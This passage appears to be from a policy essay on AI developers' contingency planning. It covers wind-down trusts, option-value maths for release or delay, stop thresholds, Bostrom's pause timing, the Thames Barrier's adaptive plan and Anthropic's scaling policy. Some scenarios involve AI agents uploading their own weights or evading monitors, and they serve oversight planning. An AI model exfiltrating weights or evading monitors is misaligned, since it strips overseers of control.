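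Most of the money would go on people and computing power. Keeping 80 security and safety staff for a year at $1 million each would cost $80 million. If computing and storage cost another $120 million, the developer would need to put $200 million into a trust that its creditors could not reach. It would have to do this while it was financially healthy, because courts can reverse some payments that a company makes shortly before bankruptcy. Part of the staff's pay should come at the end of the year, since rivals would start recruiting them the day the company failed and their shares in the company might be worthless.

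The amount of cash left should determine when a developer starts closing down. If closing down safely takes six months, the developer should begin while it can still pay for six months, whatever investors have promised. Credit Suisse quickly lost its customers' confidence while it still had capital, and a developer that depends on fresh investment could run short of cash just as quickly.

AI has no counterpart to the FDIC, which has its own insurance fund and decades of practice. Schneier on Security proposes that the United States nationalise AI companies that fail in the markets and turn them into national laboratories. This would give the weights an owner with no need to sell them. The government might well want to act, since Wu (2026) describes the bankruptcy of heavily indebted defence contractors as a national security risk, and officials would probably see a frontier developer's bankruptcy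 the same way. But a government that started planning a takeover only after the collapse would have to improvise, as the Swiss did with their decree. Nationalisation would also do little about staff or copies of the weights in other countries.

A contract could cover some of the gap in the meantime. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on outside control of AI laboratories, argues that a laboratory's agreement should specify what happens if the laboratory withdraws or restructures. It also says funders, insurers and cloud providers should make their support conditional on supervision. A cloud company could, for instance, promise to keep the weights locked and the monitoring running for 90 days after a developer stopped paying, and take its fee from the trust. The paper acknowledges that such arrangements bind only those who sign them.

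The FDIC's 48-hour test would work well for developers, preferably without the four weeks' notice. An outsider would ask for a current list of every copy of the weights, the people who hold the keys, the staff needed to keep monitoring running and the bills due that month. A developer could easily fail to account for every copy of the weights, as OpenAI's slow search for versions of its withdrawn model in July 2026 suggests.

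## Option value in a decision to release, wait or stop

Shutdowns, capping stacks and living wills limit the damage once a failure has begun. A developer can also delay a model's release to learn more about it, which may prevent the failure but postpones any benefits. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for factories, mines and wild land. They measure the value of waiting in two ways, which can give different results for the same decision.

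### Quasi-option value and real option value

Arrow and Fisher introduced quasi-option value in 1974, and Henry published on the same problem that year. A typical case is a plan to build in a wild valley that nobody could restore afterwards. A simple cost-benefit analysis compares building now with never building, so it leaves out what people might learn about the valley in the meantime. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with the prospect of learning, minus the value of waiting without it. According to the OECD, it matters when outcomes are uncertain, a choice can't be reversed, and there is a chance to learn more.

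Real option value is the value of a decision that can be postponed, minus its value if it must be made now or never. The concept comes from the study of business investment, and Dixit and Pindyck set it out in a 1994 book. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 now, but from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86.

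If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because losing a year of sales would outweigh what it could learn by waiting.

Quasi-option value is never negative, because nobody has to act on new information. But Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that an irreversible step can still be the best one, correcting another economist who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting. A developer therefore cannot justify a delay just by showing that it would learn something.

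Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out how quasi-option value and real option value are related. The first is the value of learning if one waits, and the second is the net value of waiting if one will learn.

### A release with a one-in-ten chance of disaster

Suppose a developer has finished a model and thinks it is safe with probability 0.9. Across everyone affected, releasing the model now gains $1 billion if it is safe and loses $6 billion if it is not. The expected value is 0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $6 billion = $300 million, so a simple cost-benefit analysis favours release.

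The developer could instead test the model for some months, but the delay would reduce the gain from a safe release to 80. If the test is perfect, the developer releases the model only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. If the developer learns nothing and releases the model anyway, waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 600 = 12.

The quasi-option value is 72 − 12 = 60. The real option value is 72 − 30 = 42, because a developer that had to decide now or never would release the model and expect a value of 30. Traeger's equation gives the same result by adding the value of a later release without learning to the quasi-option value, then subtracting the value of releasing now: 60 + 12 − 30 = 42. When releasing now is better than waiting, the real option value is zero.

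The difference affects the budget for testing. The developer should pay at most 42, or $420 million, for the perfect test, because without it the developer would release the model at once and expect 30. A budget equal to the quasi-option value of 60 would be too high. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, similarly distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

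If the developer were less confident and put the probability of safety at 0.8, releasing now would be worth −40, so the developer would not release the model without learning more. Waiting for the perfect test would be worth 64, and both kinds of option value would also equal 64.

In the example, releasing now has a positive expected value once the developer is about 86 percent sure that the model is safe, but it is better than waiting for the perfect test only above about 97 percent. Between these figures, a developer that compares releasing only with never releasing will release the model when it should wait.

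### A poor test can make waiting pointless

No developer has a perfect test. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and the available test catches 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. The chance that the model is safe and passes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that it is dangerous and passes is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. If releasing a safe model after the test gains 80 and releasing a dangerous one loses 600, waiting is worth 0.81 × 80 − 0.07 × 600 = 22.8, which is less than the 30 from releasing now.

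The quasi-option value is still 10.8, because the test gives the developer some information. The real option value is zero, because that information is worth less than the loss from the delay. With the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to catch more than 42 percent of dangerous models to justify the delay.

Delay is not always the safe choice. A developer that postpones a release by three months to run weak tests may lose much of the benefit and still release a dangerous model. Instead of releasing now or relying on weak tests, the developer could improve the tests or make the release easier to undo.

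### When rollback can replace delay

Suppose the developer can detect a dangerous model after release and withdraw it in time to prevent a share *r* of the harm. Releasing now is then worth 90 − 60 × (1 − *r*), or 30 + 60*r*. This is more than the 72 from waiting for the perfect test if *r* is greater than 0.7.

| Situation | Release now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting brings a perfect test | 30 | 72 | Wait |
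| Waiting brings no learning | 30 | 12 | Release |
| The test catches 30% of dangerous models and fails 10% of safe ones | 30 | 22.8 | Release |
| Perfect test, but rollback would prevent 80% of the harm | 78 | 72 | Release |

A good contingency plan can therefore replace delay, and it needs to prevent less harm to do so when the test is imperfect. If the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and fails 10 percent of safe ones, releasing now is better than waiting if rollback prevents at least just under half of the harm.

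How fast staff must act to achieve a given *r* depends on how quickly the harm builds up. If it accumulates evenly over ten hours, they have to notice it and stop the model within three hours to prevent 70 percent. OpenAI would barely have managed this on September 20, 2026, when detecting the problem and stopping the run took up to two and three-quarter hours in all. If most of the harm comes in the first few minutes, or if one user needs only a single answer to build a weapon, even a quick rollback prevents very little. For a model with published weights, *r* is close to zero.

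A company might simply assert a high *r*, as BP did with its figure for oil recovery. A developer that releases early because it can roll back should take *r* from a timed, unannounced drill that includes the time taken to notice the problem.

By the same arithmetic, a company that expects to bear less than 30 percent of the losses but receive all the gains would do better by releasing now, even though waiting would be better overall. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) finds a similar conflict between private and social interests in a game where software defenders get a new model before its general release. A laboratory that weighs its own cost of delay may give defenders a shorter head start over attackers than would be best for society.

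### When to stop a run

Stopping a training run or an agent is a different decision, because the staff on duty may have only minutes to make it. Let *p* be the probability that the activity is doing serious harm, *C* the loss from stopping it, and *H* the harm that stopping would avert if the alarm is real. Stopping causes the loss *C* whether or not the alarm is real, while continuing causes an expected avoidable harm of *p* × *H*. Staff should therefore stop when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

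Suppose an engineer's monitor flags an agent for uploading an encrypted file. Pausing the agents immediately, until morning, would cost $2 million, but would avert $1 billion in harm if the file contains the model's weights. She should pause them if she thinks the chance of theft is above one in 500. Hardly anyone who saw a strange upload at night could honestly put the chance lower.

Only the harm that a stop would still avert counts toward its value. If the upload were almost finished, a stop might avert only $20 million, and the threshold would rise to 10 percent, even though the danger would be greater than before. If staff wait for better evidence, stopping may no longer achieve much by the time they have it. A developer can lower the threshold by making pauses cheaper.

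Suppose the engineer could settle the question in half an hour, but leaving the agents running that long would allow $100 million of the harm if the theft is real. If stopping them means losing the whole night's work, she should check first when the chance of theft is below about 2 percent and stop them first when it is higher. If she can instead pause them for half an hour, at a cost of $125,000, and then let them resume where they left off, she should pause before checking whenever the chance is above 0.125 percent. For this reason alone, a pause that engineers can easily reverse is worth building. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which lets staff check before they pause, therefore suits weak alerts better than strong ones.

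Low thresholds produce many false alarms. If the engineer stopped the agents at every alert with a one-in-500 chance of being real, 499 of 500 stops would be unnecessary, and staff might begin to ignore the alerts. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith model weather warnings that people obey only some of the time. If the probability that people obey is fixed, the best threshold stays the same, because obeying half the warnings halves both the harm prevented and the disruption caused. But if false alarms make people less likely to obey, a somewhat higher threshold may prevent more harm. An automatic pause avoids this problem, as long as it works, because it doesn't depend on staff responding to the alert.

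The formula needs a probability, and often nobody has a credible one. The planners of London's flood defences on the Thames faced the same difficulty. But staff can still use the threshold without estimating the chance of theft if they agree that nobody can rule out a chance of one in 500.

### Whether a developer learns by waiting

The case for delay depends on useful information arriving before release. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that is independent of the irreversible step from learning that depends on it. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a valley without building on it, but an oil company usually has to drill an exploratory well to find out whether there is oil. When only the irreversible step brings information, the case for taking at least a small part of that step is stronger.

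AI developers can learn about some risks before releasing a model, but about others only afterwards. They can test an unreleased model for dangerous hacking skills, and red-teaming found flaws in OpenAI's defences while training was on hold. But OpenAI discovered how GPT-4o's flattery affected people only after it had released the update, and leaving the model on a server for another month would not have revealed those effects.

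A limited release is often the best way to learn. Suppose giving the model in the example to a small group would reveal whether it is safe, but would expose the world to 5 percent of the possible harm. The expected harm from the trial is 0.1 × 600 × 0.05 = 3. Ignoring any benefit during the trial, the plan is worth 72 − 3 = 69, far more than releasing now or waiting for weak tests. A limited release works for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad advice, but less well for a model that could help one person start an epidemic, since that person might be in the trial group.

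*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), written by an employee of a venture capital firm, models the corresponding choice for companies that buy AI. A company can deploy a system fully, wait, or run a pilot that costs less and teaches its staff how to use the technology. The pilot is better than waiting when the expected value of what the staff learn is greater than the pilot's cost. The paper also finds that faster progress can be a reason to postpone full deployment, because a company that commits now may be stuck with a system that gets few of the later improvements. The model leaves out competition, which probably makes waiting look better than it is for many buyers.

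In Tewari's model, immediate deployment becomes more attractive when a system is modular, meaning that the customer can easily replace the AI model inside it. Customers who build modular systems to get upgrades would also find it easier to move to a fallback when a developer withdraws a model.

Delay can help even when the developer learns nothing, because others can use the time to prepare. If software companies used a few months' head start to repair flaws and halved the harm in the example to 300, waiting without any learning would be worth 72 − 30 = 42, more than the 30 from an immediate release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes such a head start in a model of open-weight releases and weighs it against the yearly loss from delay and the harm that accumulates before release. In this model, the chance that chosen defenders have finished their preparations rises quickly at first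 and then levels off. If they need six months on average, a six-month head start gives them a 63 percent chance of finishing, and a year gives them about 86 percent.

### Options that nobody would use

Waiting is valuable only if bad news would change the decision. Adner and Levinthal, in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), argue that companies often describe a project as an option when they would never abandon it. Spending money in stages makes an investment flexible only if the company is able to stop, and companies are bad at stopping.

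Projects are hard to stop partly because nobody can prove that one cannot succeed. A failed trial shows only that the project did not work in that form, by that date and with that budget, so its supporters can always propose another version or another market. Adner and Levinthal also contrast executives who hold a portfolio of options with managers of a single project, who in effect are the option and may damage their careers by abandoning the project. At one technology firm, they heard of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally marked for closure but that kept surviving.

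The same thing can happen to a dangerous model. In the example, suppose that when the perfect test finds the model dangerous, managers override the result with probability *s*. Waiting is then worth 72 − 60*s*, so if *s* exceeds 0.7, the company would do better to release the model immediately. A company that always releases in the end gets only 12 from waiting, the same as if it had learned nothing, however good its tests are.

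Repeated testing is a less obvious way to override a result. A dangerous model passes the weak test 70 percent of the time. If the company runs an independent second test after every failure and accepts a pass, the model passes 91 percent of the time. Engineers usually change something between the tests, and sometimes the change solves the problem. If it does not, the second test mostly gives a dangerous model another chance to pass.

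Adner and Levinthal recommend deciding in advance how far a project may change, when it must end and what counts as failure. For a model release, the developer would write down before testing which results would make it abandon the model, how many attempts at repair it will allow, and who outside the project will judge the results. Adner and Levinthal acknowledge that strict rules can lead a company to discard something valuable it discovered along the way. A developer can reduce this loss by keeping the research and giving up only the model.

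They also expect companies that really use options to abandon projects earlier and more often than others, so outsiders can look for abandoned projects. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September 20 incident, and it deactivated the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. These decisions are better evidence than any promise would be that OpenAI's pauses can end in abandoning a model rather than releasing it late. But these are only two cases, and neither model was a finished product that customers were waiting for.

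### Whether the option stays open

A developer that waits may lose the choice it was waiting to make. Pindyck mentions firms that cannot delay because a patent is about to expire or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. The usual objection to pausing in AI is that rivals may act first. In the example, waiting for a perfect test is worthwhile unless the delay reduces the gain from a safe release from 100 to about 33. A rival's launch could reduce the gain that much, but a delay of a few weeks seldom would.

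Thieves can also take the decision away from the developer. If there were a 20 percent chance of theft during the wait, and a stolen dangerous model did as much harm as a released one, waiting for the perfect test would be worth 60 instead of 72. That is still twice the value of releasing now, but with a weaker test the risk of theft could change the decision. A company that holds back a dangerous model should pay for strong security as part of the cost of waiting.

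The argument also assumes that release is harder to reverse than delay. This is plainly true of published weights. It is less clear for a model that the developer can withdraw from its own servers, because delay can also cause losses that cannot be undone, such as the months in which people went without a useful medical model.

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI product releases using a similar distinction. A company can make cheap changes that are easy to reverse, or expensive ones that are not. Debt can distort its decisions about the expensive changes but does not affect the timing of the cheap ones. The company may also publish less information about an AI model's performance and safety shortly before a major change. If this theoretical prediction is right, customers and regulators will know least just before the company makes the changes that are hardest to undo.

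### Bostrom on when a pause is worth most

A developer that can take only one long pause must decide when to take it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers this choice for AI far more capable than people. He counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing, so that people who now have about 40 years left could expect about 1,400. Delay then does great harm, because people continue to die of ordinary causes during the wait.

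In his simplest model, safety work reduces the risk that a launch kills everyone by a constant proportion each year. The best delay is (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *p*₀ is the initial risk, *k* is its rate of decline, and *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, launching at once is best.

With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives a delay of about 3.2 years. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, the delay is 1.3 years. If it falls by only 2 percent a year, waiting achieves so little that launching immediately is better. Long delays make sense in this model only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it at a moderate pace.

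Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress in safety research. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can examine the system itself and use it to help with the research. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall" of weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by perhaps a year of progress that is still fast. After that, the easier problems are solved and further waiting adds less safety. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

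He also adds tests whose results are uncertain. The best plan is then a rule for responding to evidence, such that the developer launches soon after good results and keeps working after bad ones. This rule is a better model for a developer than a pause of fixed length, because a company that only announces a six-week delay hasn't said what it needs to find out.

The weakest part of Bostrom's advice is the instruction to hurry until the system exists. In his main models the catastrophe can happen only at launch, although he also considers a general rise in death rates beforehand. The Hugging Face break-in happened before any release, and a stronger system could do much worse while researchers were still learning from it. Bostrom's figures also depend heavily on the prospect of enormously longer lives. They are little help in deciding whether to delay an ordinary model when the delay would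 inconvenience customers somewhat, and a reader who gives weight to future generations would accept much longer delays.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause for safety research with a later one of the same length, and includes the danger during the pause itself. Early research protects more of the development that follows, but some of its results may not apply to later models. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results remain useful, the early pause is best. Waiting can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early results would have become less useful, and even then the later pause may be too dangerous.

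The best time to pause for safety research depends mainly on whether findings from today's models will still apply to much stronger ones. Nobody knows, and the answer probably varies by subject. Methods for isolating a network or stopping every copy of a model should remain useful for years, so a developer has little reason to postpone that work. Findings about one model's inclinations may not hold for the next, so a pause to study them would be more useful once the new model exists.

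Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, and computing power may accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards. He is more favourable to a leading developer using some of its own lead for precautions, since such a pause needs no new enforcement authority and ends by itself when competitors catch up. By his account, however, the leaders are only a few months ahead, so a developer should save that time for the stage at which it expects to learn most.

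### The same argument against early AI laws

Opponents of early regulation also appeal to option value. In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a real option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. Passing a law gives up some of that flexibility, and Rinehart argues that legislatures should weigh this loss against the law's benefits. Rinehart adds that governments can already use consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts against harmful AI.

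The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A law based on the wrong measure can be hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised their work around it. The computing threshold in California's law may turn out to be an example.

But the argument depends on the same assumptions as a developer's case for delay, and they hold less well for lawmakers. Legislatures can amend laws, as New York did with the RAISE Act before it took effect, but while they wait, companies continue to take steps that can't be reversed, such as publishing weights. The tools Rinehart mentions also work mostly after harm has occurred, which is too late for the worst cases. He argues that existential risks are a matter for federal rather than state law, and that detecting them matters more than preventing them.

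Lawmakers may also learn little by waiting if companies tell them nothing, or tell them as late as OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in. Like a pilot at one of Tewari's companies, a law that requires developers to report incidents costs relatively little and provides information for a later decision. Option value is therefore a reasonable objection to detailed rules about how developers must build their models, but a good argument for passing reporting requirements early.

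## Planning without agreed probabilities on the Thames Estuary

Calculations of option value start from a probability, such as a one-in-ten chance that a model is dangerous. London's flood planners have no such probability for how fast the sea will rise over the next century, but they still have to decide when to replace the Thames Barrier, a line of gates that shuts the river to storm tides. Their plan, Thames Estuary 2100, sets out the works London may need and the conditions under which each would be needed, and leaves the dates open to revision.

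The Environment Agency, the government body that runs the Barrier, published the plan in 2012. The Barrier has ten steel gates across 520 metres of river, according to the engineering institution IET. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, it protects 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

Engineers can use past tides to estimate the height of a storm tide that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year, and the Barrier can keep out a tide of that height today. They have no such record for the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, and experts disagree about how to model it, so this part of the danger is a case of deep uncertainty.

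### Starting from the defences

Reeder and Ranger explain in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* why the Thames team began by asking how much water the existing defences could take, rather than by designing defences to match a climate forecast, as planners often do. (Reeder worked for the Environment Agency, so this is partly an insider's account.) The team identified the points at which the walls would reach their limit, the Barrier would no longer meet the 1-in-1,000 standard, and even a modified Barrier would fail. If the sea rose by five metres, London might have to abandon some land.

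The team only then compared these limits with a range of possible futures. Its initial worst case was a deliberately pessimistic rise of 4.2 metres in extreme water levels by 2100. Later modelling cut the worst case to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 90 centimetres, but the near-term recommendations stayed the same.

This is encouraging, but it was an easy test because the near-term work was mostly maintaining the defences and preparing to raise them, which would have been sensible under either worst case.

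Estimates still differ widely. The agency now plans for average sea level at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, to rise 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, which is the highest scenario in the official projections. A study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, but more than 15 metres by 2300 in a worst case with unstable ice sheets, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026).

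### Works in sequence

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options for the Barrier. The agency could upgrade the existing gates, with or without marshes that store flood water, or build a new barrier at one of two sites downstream. The other three would add locks for ships and a second set of gates, at either new site or at the existing Barrier.

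London will probably need the second gates and locks by 2120, whichever option the agency chooses first. Building them now would cost more than current projections justify. Much later, the city may need a permanently closed barrage. Each step keeps the next one possible, so the agency can choose a barrier for 2070 without deciding what the estuary will look like in 2200.

The agency also fixes the heights of future walls but keeps the construction dates flexible. If the sea rises faster than expected, the same wall is built sooner. Engineers can therefore design it without knowing what year London will need it.

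To stay flexible, the agency needs rights to land for every option until it chooses one, including some land it will never build on. It is considering two areas, of four and seven square kilometres, in a part of England where many others want the land.

The agency decides whether dates should move by reviewing ten indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten years. The indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and how often the Barrier closes. More than about 50 closures a year on average would leave too little time for maintenance. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that repeatedly simulates tides, surges and forecasting improvements to project the lowest, average and highest number of closures. Planners can thus use probabilities where they have good data and a range of scenarios elsewhere.

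### How lead time sets the trigger

London took about 30 years to plan and build the existing Barrier and related works after a disastrous flood in 1953, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). The agency expects the Barrier to give the required protection until 2070. Allowing another 30 years for planning and building, its deadline for choosing what comes next is 2040.

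A trigger can also be a water level, calculated as the level at which London needs a new barrier minus the rise expected while engineers build it. Suppose, for illustration, that London needs the barrier once the sea is 60 centimetres above its 1990 level, and that building it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 10 millimetres a year, it will rise 30 centimetres during the work, so the project must start when the sea is 30 centimetres above its 1990 level.

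The sea at Southend rose about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, it would rise 11 centimetres during construction, and the project could wait until the sea was 49 centimetres above the 1990 level, around 2126. At 15 millimetres a year, the project would have to start when the sea was 15 centimetres above the 1990 level. The sea has probably risen about 13 centimetres since 1990, so the project would have to start almost immediately.

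People who can't agree how fast the sea will rise therefore can't agree on the trigger either. But they can choose which rate they want to be safe against, and make that choice matter less by shortening the lead time. If the agency cut the lead time to 20 years by securing land and finishing designs in advance, the trigger for a sea-level rise of 10 millimetres a year would move from 30 to 40 centimetres. That would give planners another ten years to observe how fast the sea is rising.

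The trigger also needs a margin for slow detection. With reviews every five years, the sea could pass the trigger just after one review and rise another five centimetres before the next, so a careful planner would subtract those five centimetres from the trigger too.

### What the reviews changed

The agency finished its first full revision of the plan in 2023. Three of the dates moved:

| Work | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Current deadline |
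|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the walls upstream again | 2100 | 2090 |

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the agency made the deadline for choosing the Barrier's future ten years earlier, to allow more time for planning and approval before construction, but kept the date by which the new defence should be working. The agency also reopened all the options because their costs and benefits had moved closer together, and it will reassess them by 2030. The 2012 plan had favoured just two options, and a city that had already bought land for only those two would have found it harder to switch to another.

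In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Barrier might not last until 2070. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), senior agency officials had told ministers that London may need a replacement between 2050 and 2060 because the agency is closing the gates more often than it had anticipated. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that the structure is wearing out faster and that a replacement could cost at least £20 billion. Earlier public estimates were £6 billion to £9 billion.

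If construction takes 30 years, a new barrier needed a decision in 2020 to be ready by 2050, and needs one by 2030 to be ready by 2060. A decision in 2040 could leave London relying on a worn-out Barrier for ten to twenty years. Hannah Cloke, a hydrologist quoted in *Before the flood*, had already criticised the agency's "wait-and-see attitude" because the first Barrier took 31 years.

Higher walls upstream would still give the agency more time, because it could leave the gates open on more tides. From 2035 it plans to stop closing them for smaller river floods. However, Rosanes reports that some in the agency doubt the upstream work is feasible, since so many landowners have to cooperate. The agency maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's fixed defences, but in London an 1879 law lets it repair a neglected wall and bill the owner.

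The planners studied the uncertainty about the sea closely, but the dates that now look wrong depend at least as much on how long the Barrier lasts and how long a new one takes to build. A developer could make the same mistake by studying every way a model might misbehave while assuming that its own shutdown tools will work and that it can hire responders in a month.

### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

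Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research institute RAND, is meant to expose such assumptions. Mengesha recommends it for AI safety policies. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, varying everything they are unsure of. They identify the futures in which the plan fails and look for what those futures have in common. Then they change the plan and test it again. Decision-makers consider probabilities late, if at all, when they ask whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to justify the cost of removing them.

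Suppose a developer's models may soon automate most of its research. The developer has to decide how much standby capacity to build first. This capacity consists of the responders, secure computers and shutdown tools it keeps ready for a severe failure. It plans for six responders on each shift. An incident occupies three of them if the automatic stop works and all six if it doesn't.

The developer would vary the number of incidents in a night and whether the automatic stop works. The plan fails if three incidents coincide, or if two coincide while the stop is broken. A second, independent way to stop the models would remove the latter weakness, and people can see this without agreeing on how often either case will happen. It may well be cheaper than doubling the shift. A real analysis would also vary how quickly research speeds up, whether the monitors can be trusted and whether the cloud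 company can be reached.

### Choosing the smallest regret

Some decisions remain after the cheap repairs, such as how large the standby team should be. Minimax regret is a rule for making them without probabilities. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that future. Planners using the rule choose the option whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

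The table gives invented costs in millions of dollars, including standby capacity and the losses to everyone affected by failures. Regrets are in brackets.

| Standby capacity | Slow automation, minor incidents | Fast automation, incidents staff can contain | Fast automation, models evade the monitors | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, costing 10 | 10 (0) | 510 (310) | 2,010 (1,310) | 1,310 |
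| Medium, costing 100 | 100 (90) | 200 (0) | 1,000 (300) | 300 |
| Large, costing 400 | 400 (390) | 450 (250) | 700 (0) | 390 |

If the models evade the monitors, for instance, the large capacity is the best choice, at a cost of 700. The medium capacity costs 1,000 in that future, so its regret is 300. That is its largest regret in any future, and the rule selects the medium capacity. A developer that cared only about the worst possible cost would choose the large capacity, because it never costs more than 700.

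Critics usually object that such methods bring probabilities back in through the choice of scenarios, and they are largely right. Suppose someone adds a future in which thieves steal an automated researcher, and total costs are 6,010 with the small capacity, 3,000 with the medium and 1,500 with the large. The largest regret of the medium capacity rises to 1,500, and the rule now selects the large one. Excluding theft as too far-fetched is therefore a judgement about probability that, in effect, determines which capacity is chosen.

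Minimax regret also has an odder flaw, in that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. If we leave out the theft and add a fourth option that costs 500 and prevents every loss, the rule rejects that option because its largest regret is 490. But the new option lowers the best achievable cost in the third future to 500, which raises the medium capacity's largest regret to 500. The rule then chooses the large capacity instead of the medium, although the costs and losses of both are the same as before.

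The table is therefore better for identifying disagreements than for resolving them. If slow automation and theft were the only possible futures, the large capacity would have the lower expected cost once the chance of theft exceeded one in six. Colleagues would need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below one in six, as with the one-in-500 threshold for pausing an agent. The Thames team changed its worst case and found that its near-term advice still held. If adding one scenario changes a developer's advice, the developer should tell its board.

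### Adding capacity as models improve

The developer does not have to choose one size permanently. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out adaptive pathways as a general method. Planners work out when each measure will stop being good enough, map the measures that could follow it, and watch for signs that it is time to switch. The Environment Agency calls its plan, which came earlier, a frontrunner of the approach.

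The developer could start with the medium capacity and prepare to expand it. As its equivalent of securing land, it could sign contracts with trained responders, reserve space in a secure data centre and write the software for a larger monitoring system before it needs them.

The developer would then need a trigger. Suppose it measures the length of the longest research project that a model can reliably finish alone, and wants the large capacity in place when that length reaches 160 hours. Expansion takes six months. If the length doubles every three months, it will quadruple during the expansion, so work has to start at 40 hours. Because growth is this fast, the developer divides the 160 hours by the expected growth, whereas the flood planner subtracts the expected rise from its threshold. If the length doubles every six weeks, the trigger falls to about 10 hours.

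A fair objection is that AI changes faster than sea level, so a review every five years would be useless to a developer. Even a test every three months could miss a full doubling, so the developer would need to lower the 40-hour trigger to 20 hours. A new model might also jump from 15 hours to 200 between tests, in which case no trigger based on the previous model would give enough warning.

But while London cannot postpone the rise of the sea, a developer can postpone its next training run until the responders are ready. Where capabilities may jump, the developer should expand its response capacity before starting the run. Waiting does nothing about rivals' models, and the developer loses time in the race with them. A shorter lead time also helps. If the developer could expand in six weeks instead of six months, it could wait to start expanding until its models reached a task length of about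 113 hours, assuming that the length doubles every three months.

### Indicators that mislead

The Thames also gives reason for caution about indicators. The agency closed the Barrier 50 times in the 2013–14 flood season, but more than ten times in only two other seasons up to 2020. In 2021 it found no statistically significant increase in closures and judged the major barriers' mechanical and electrical reliability to be high overall. Five years later, its officials were telling ministers that the Barrier might need replacing up to two decades early.

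Rosanes reports more than 221 closures since 1982, or roughly five a year, and says the agency expects 50 a year by 2035. Closures vary so much from season to season that a clear trend may appear only when there is too little time left to build anything. An AI developer that counts serious incidents would have the same problem, since a few quiet months are weak evidence that its models are safe.

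Another indicator did give some warning. The share of fixed flood defences in acceptable condition fell from 98.6 to 97.5 percent between the 2015 and 2021 reviews, just below the agency's 98 percent target, and the agency suspected that the defences were deteriorating faster than expected. Relying on a single indicator would have made it much easier to misread the situation.

An indicator can also improve without the danger falling. When the agency stops closing the Barrier for smaller river floods, closures will fall and the gates will last longer, but flood risk in parts of west London will increase unless other measures compensate. The agency has explained this trade-off openly. A developer under commercial pressure might be less open about cutting alerts by making its monitor less sensitive. To detect such a change, the developer could plant examples of misbehaviour and have an outsider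 measure how many the monitor catches.

Mengesha warns that without steady funding and attention, indicators become periodic check-ins that give no early warning. False alarms create pressure to relax the standards. The Thames plan partly guards against both problems by requiring the agency to choose an option by 2040, even if no indicator has moved. A developer could similarly set a date on which it will build the large capacity unless an outside reviewer agrees that it can wait.

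## Anthropic's promise to pause and what replaced it

A trigger or a deadline is useful only if the developer still acts on it when doing so requires a large sacrifice. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world may become more dangerous if a careful company stops alone.

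### From version 1 to version 3.4

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Once a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place or pause until they were.

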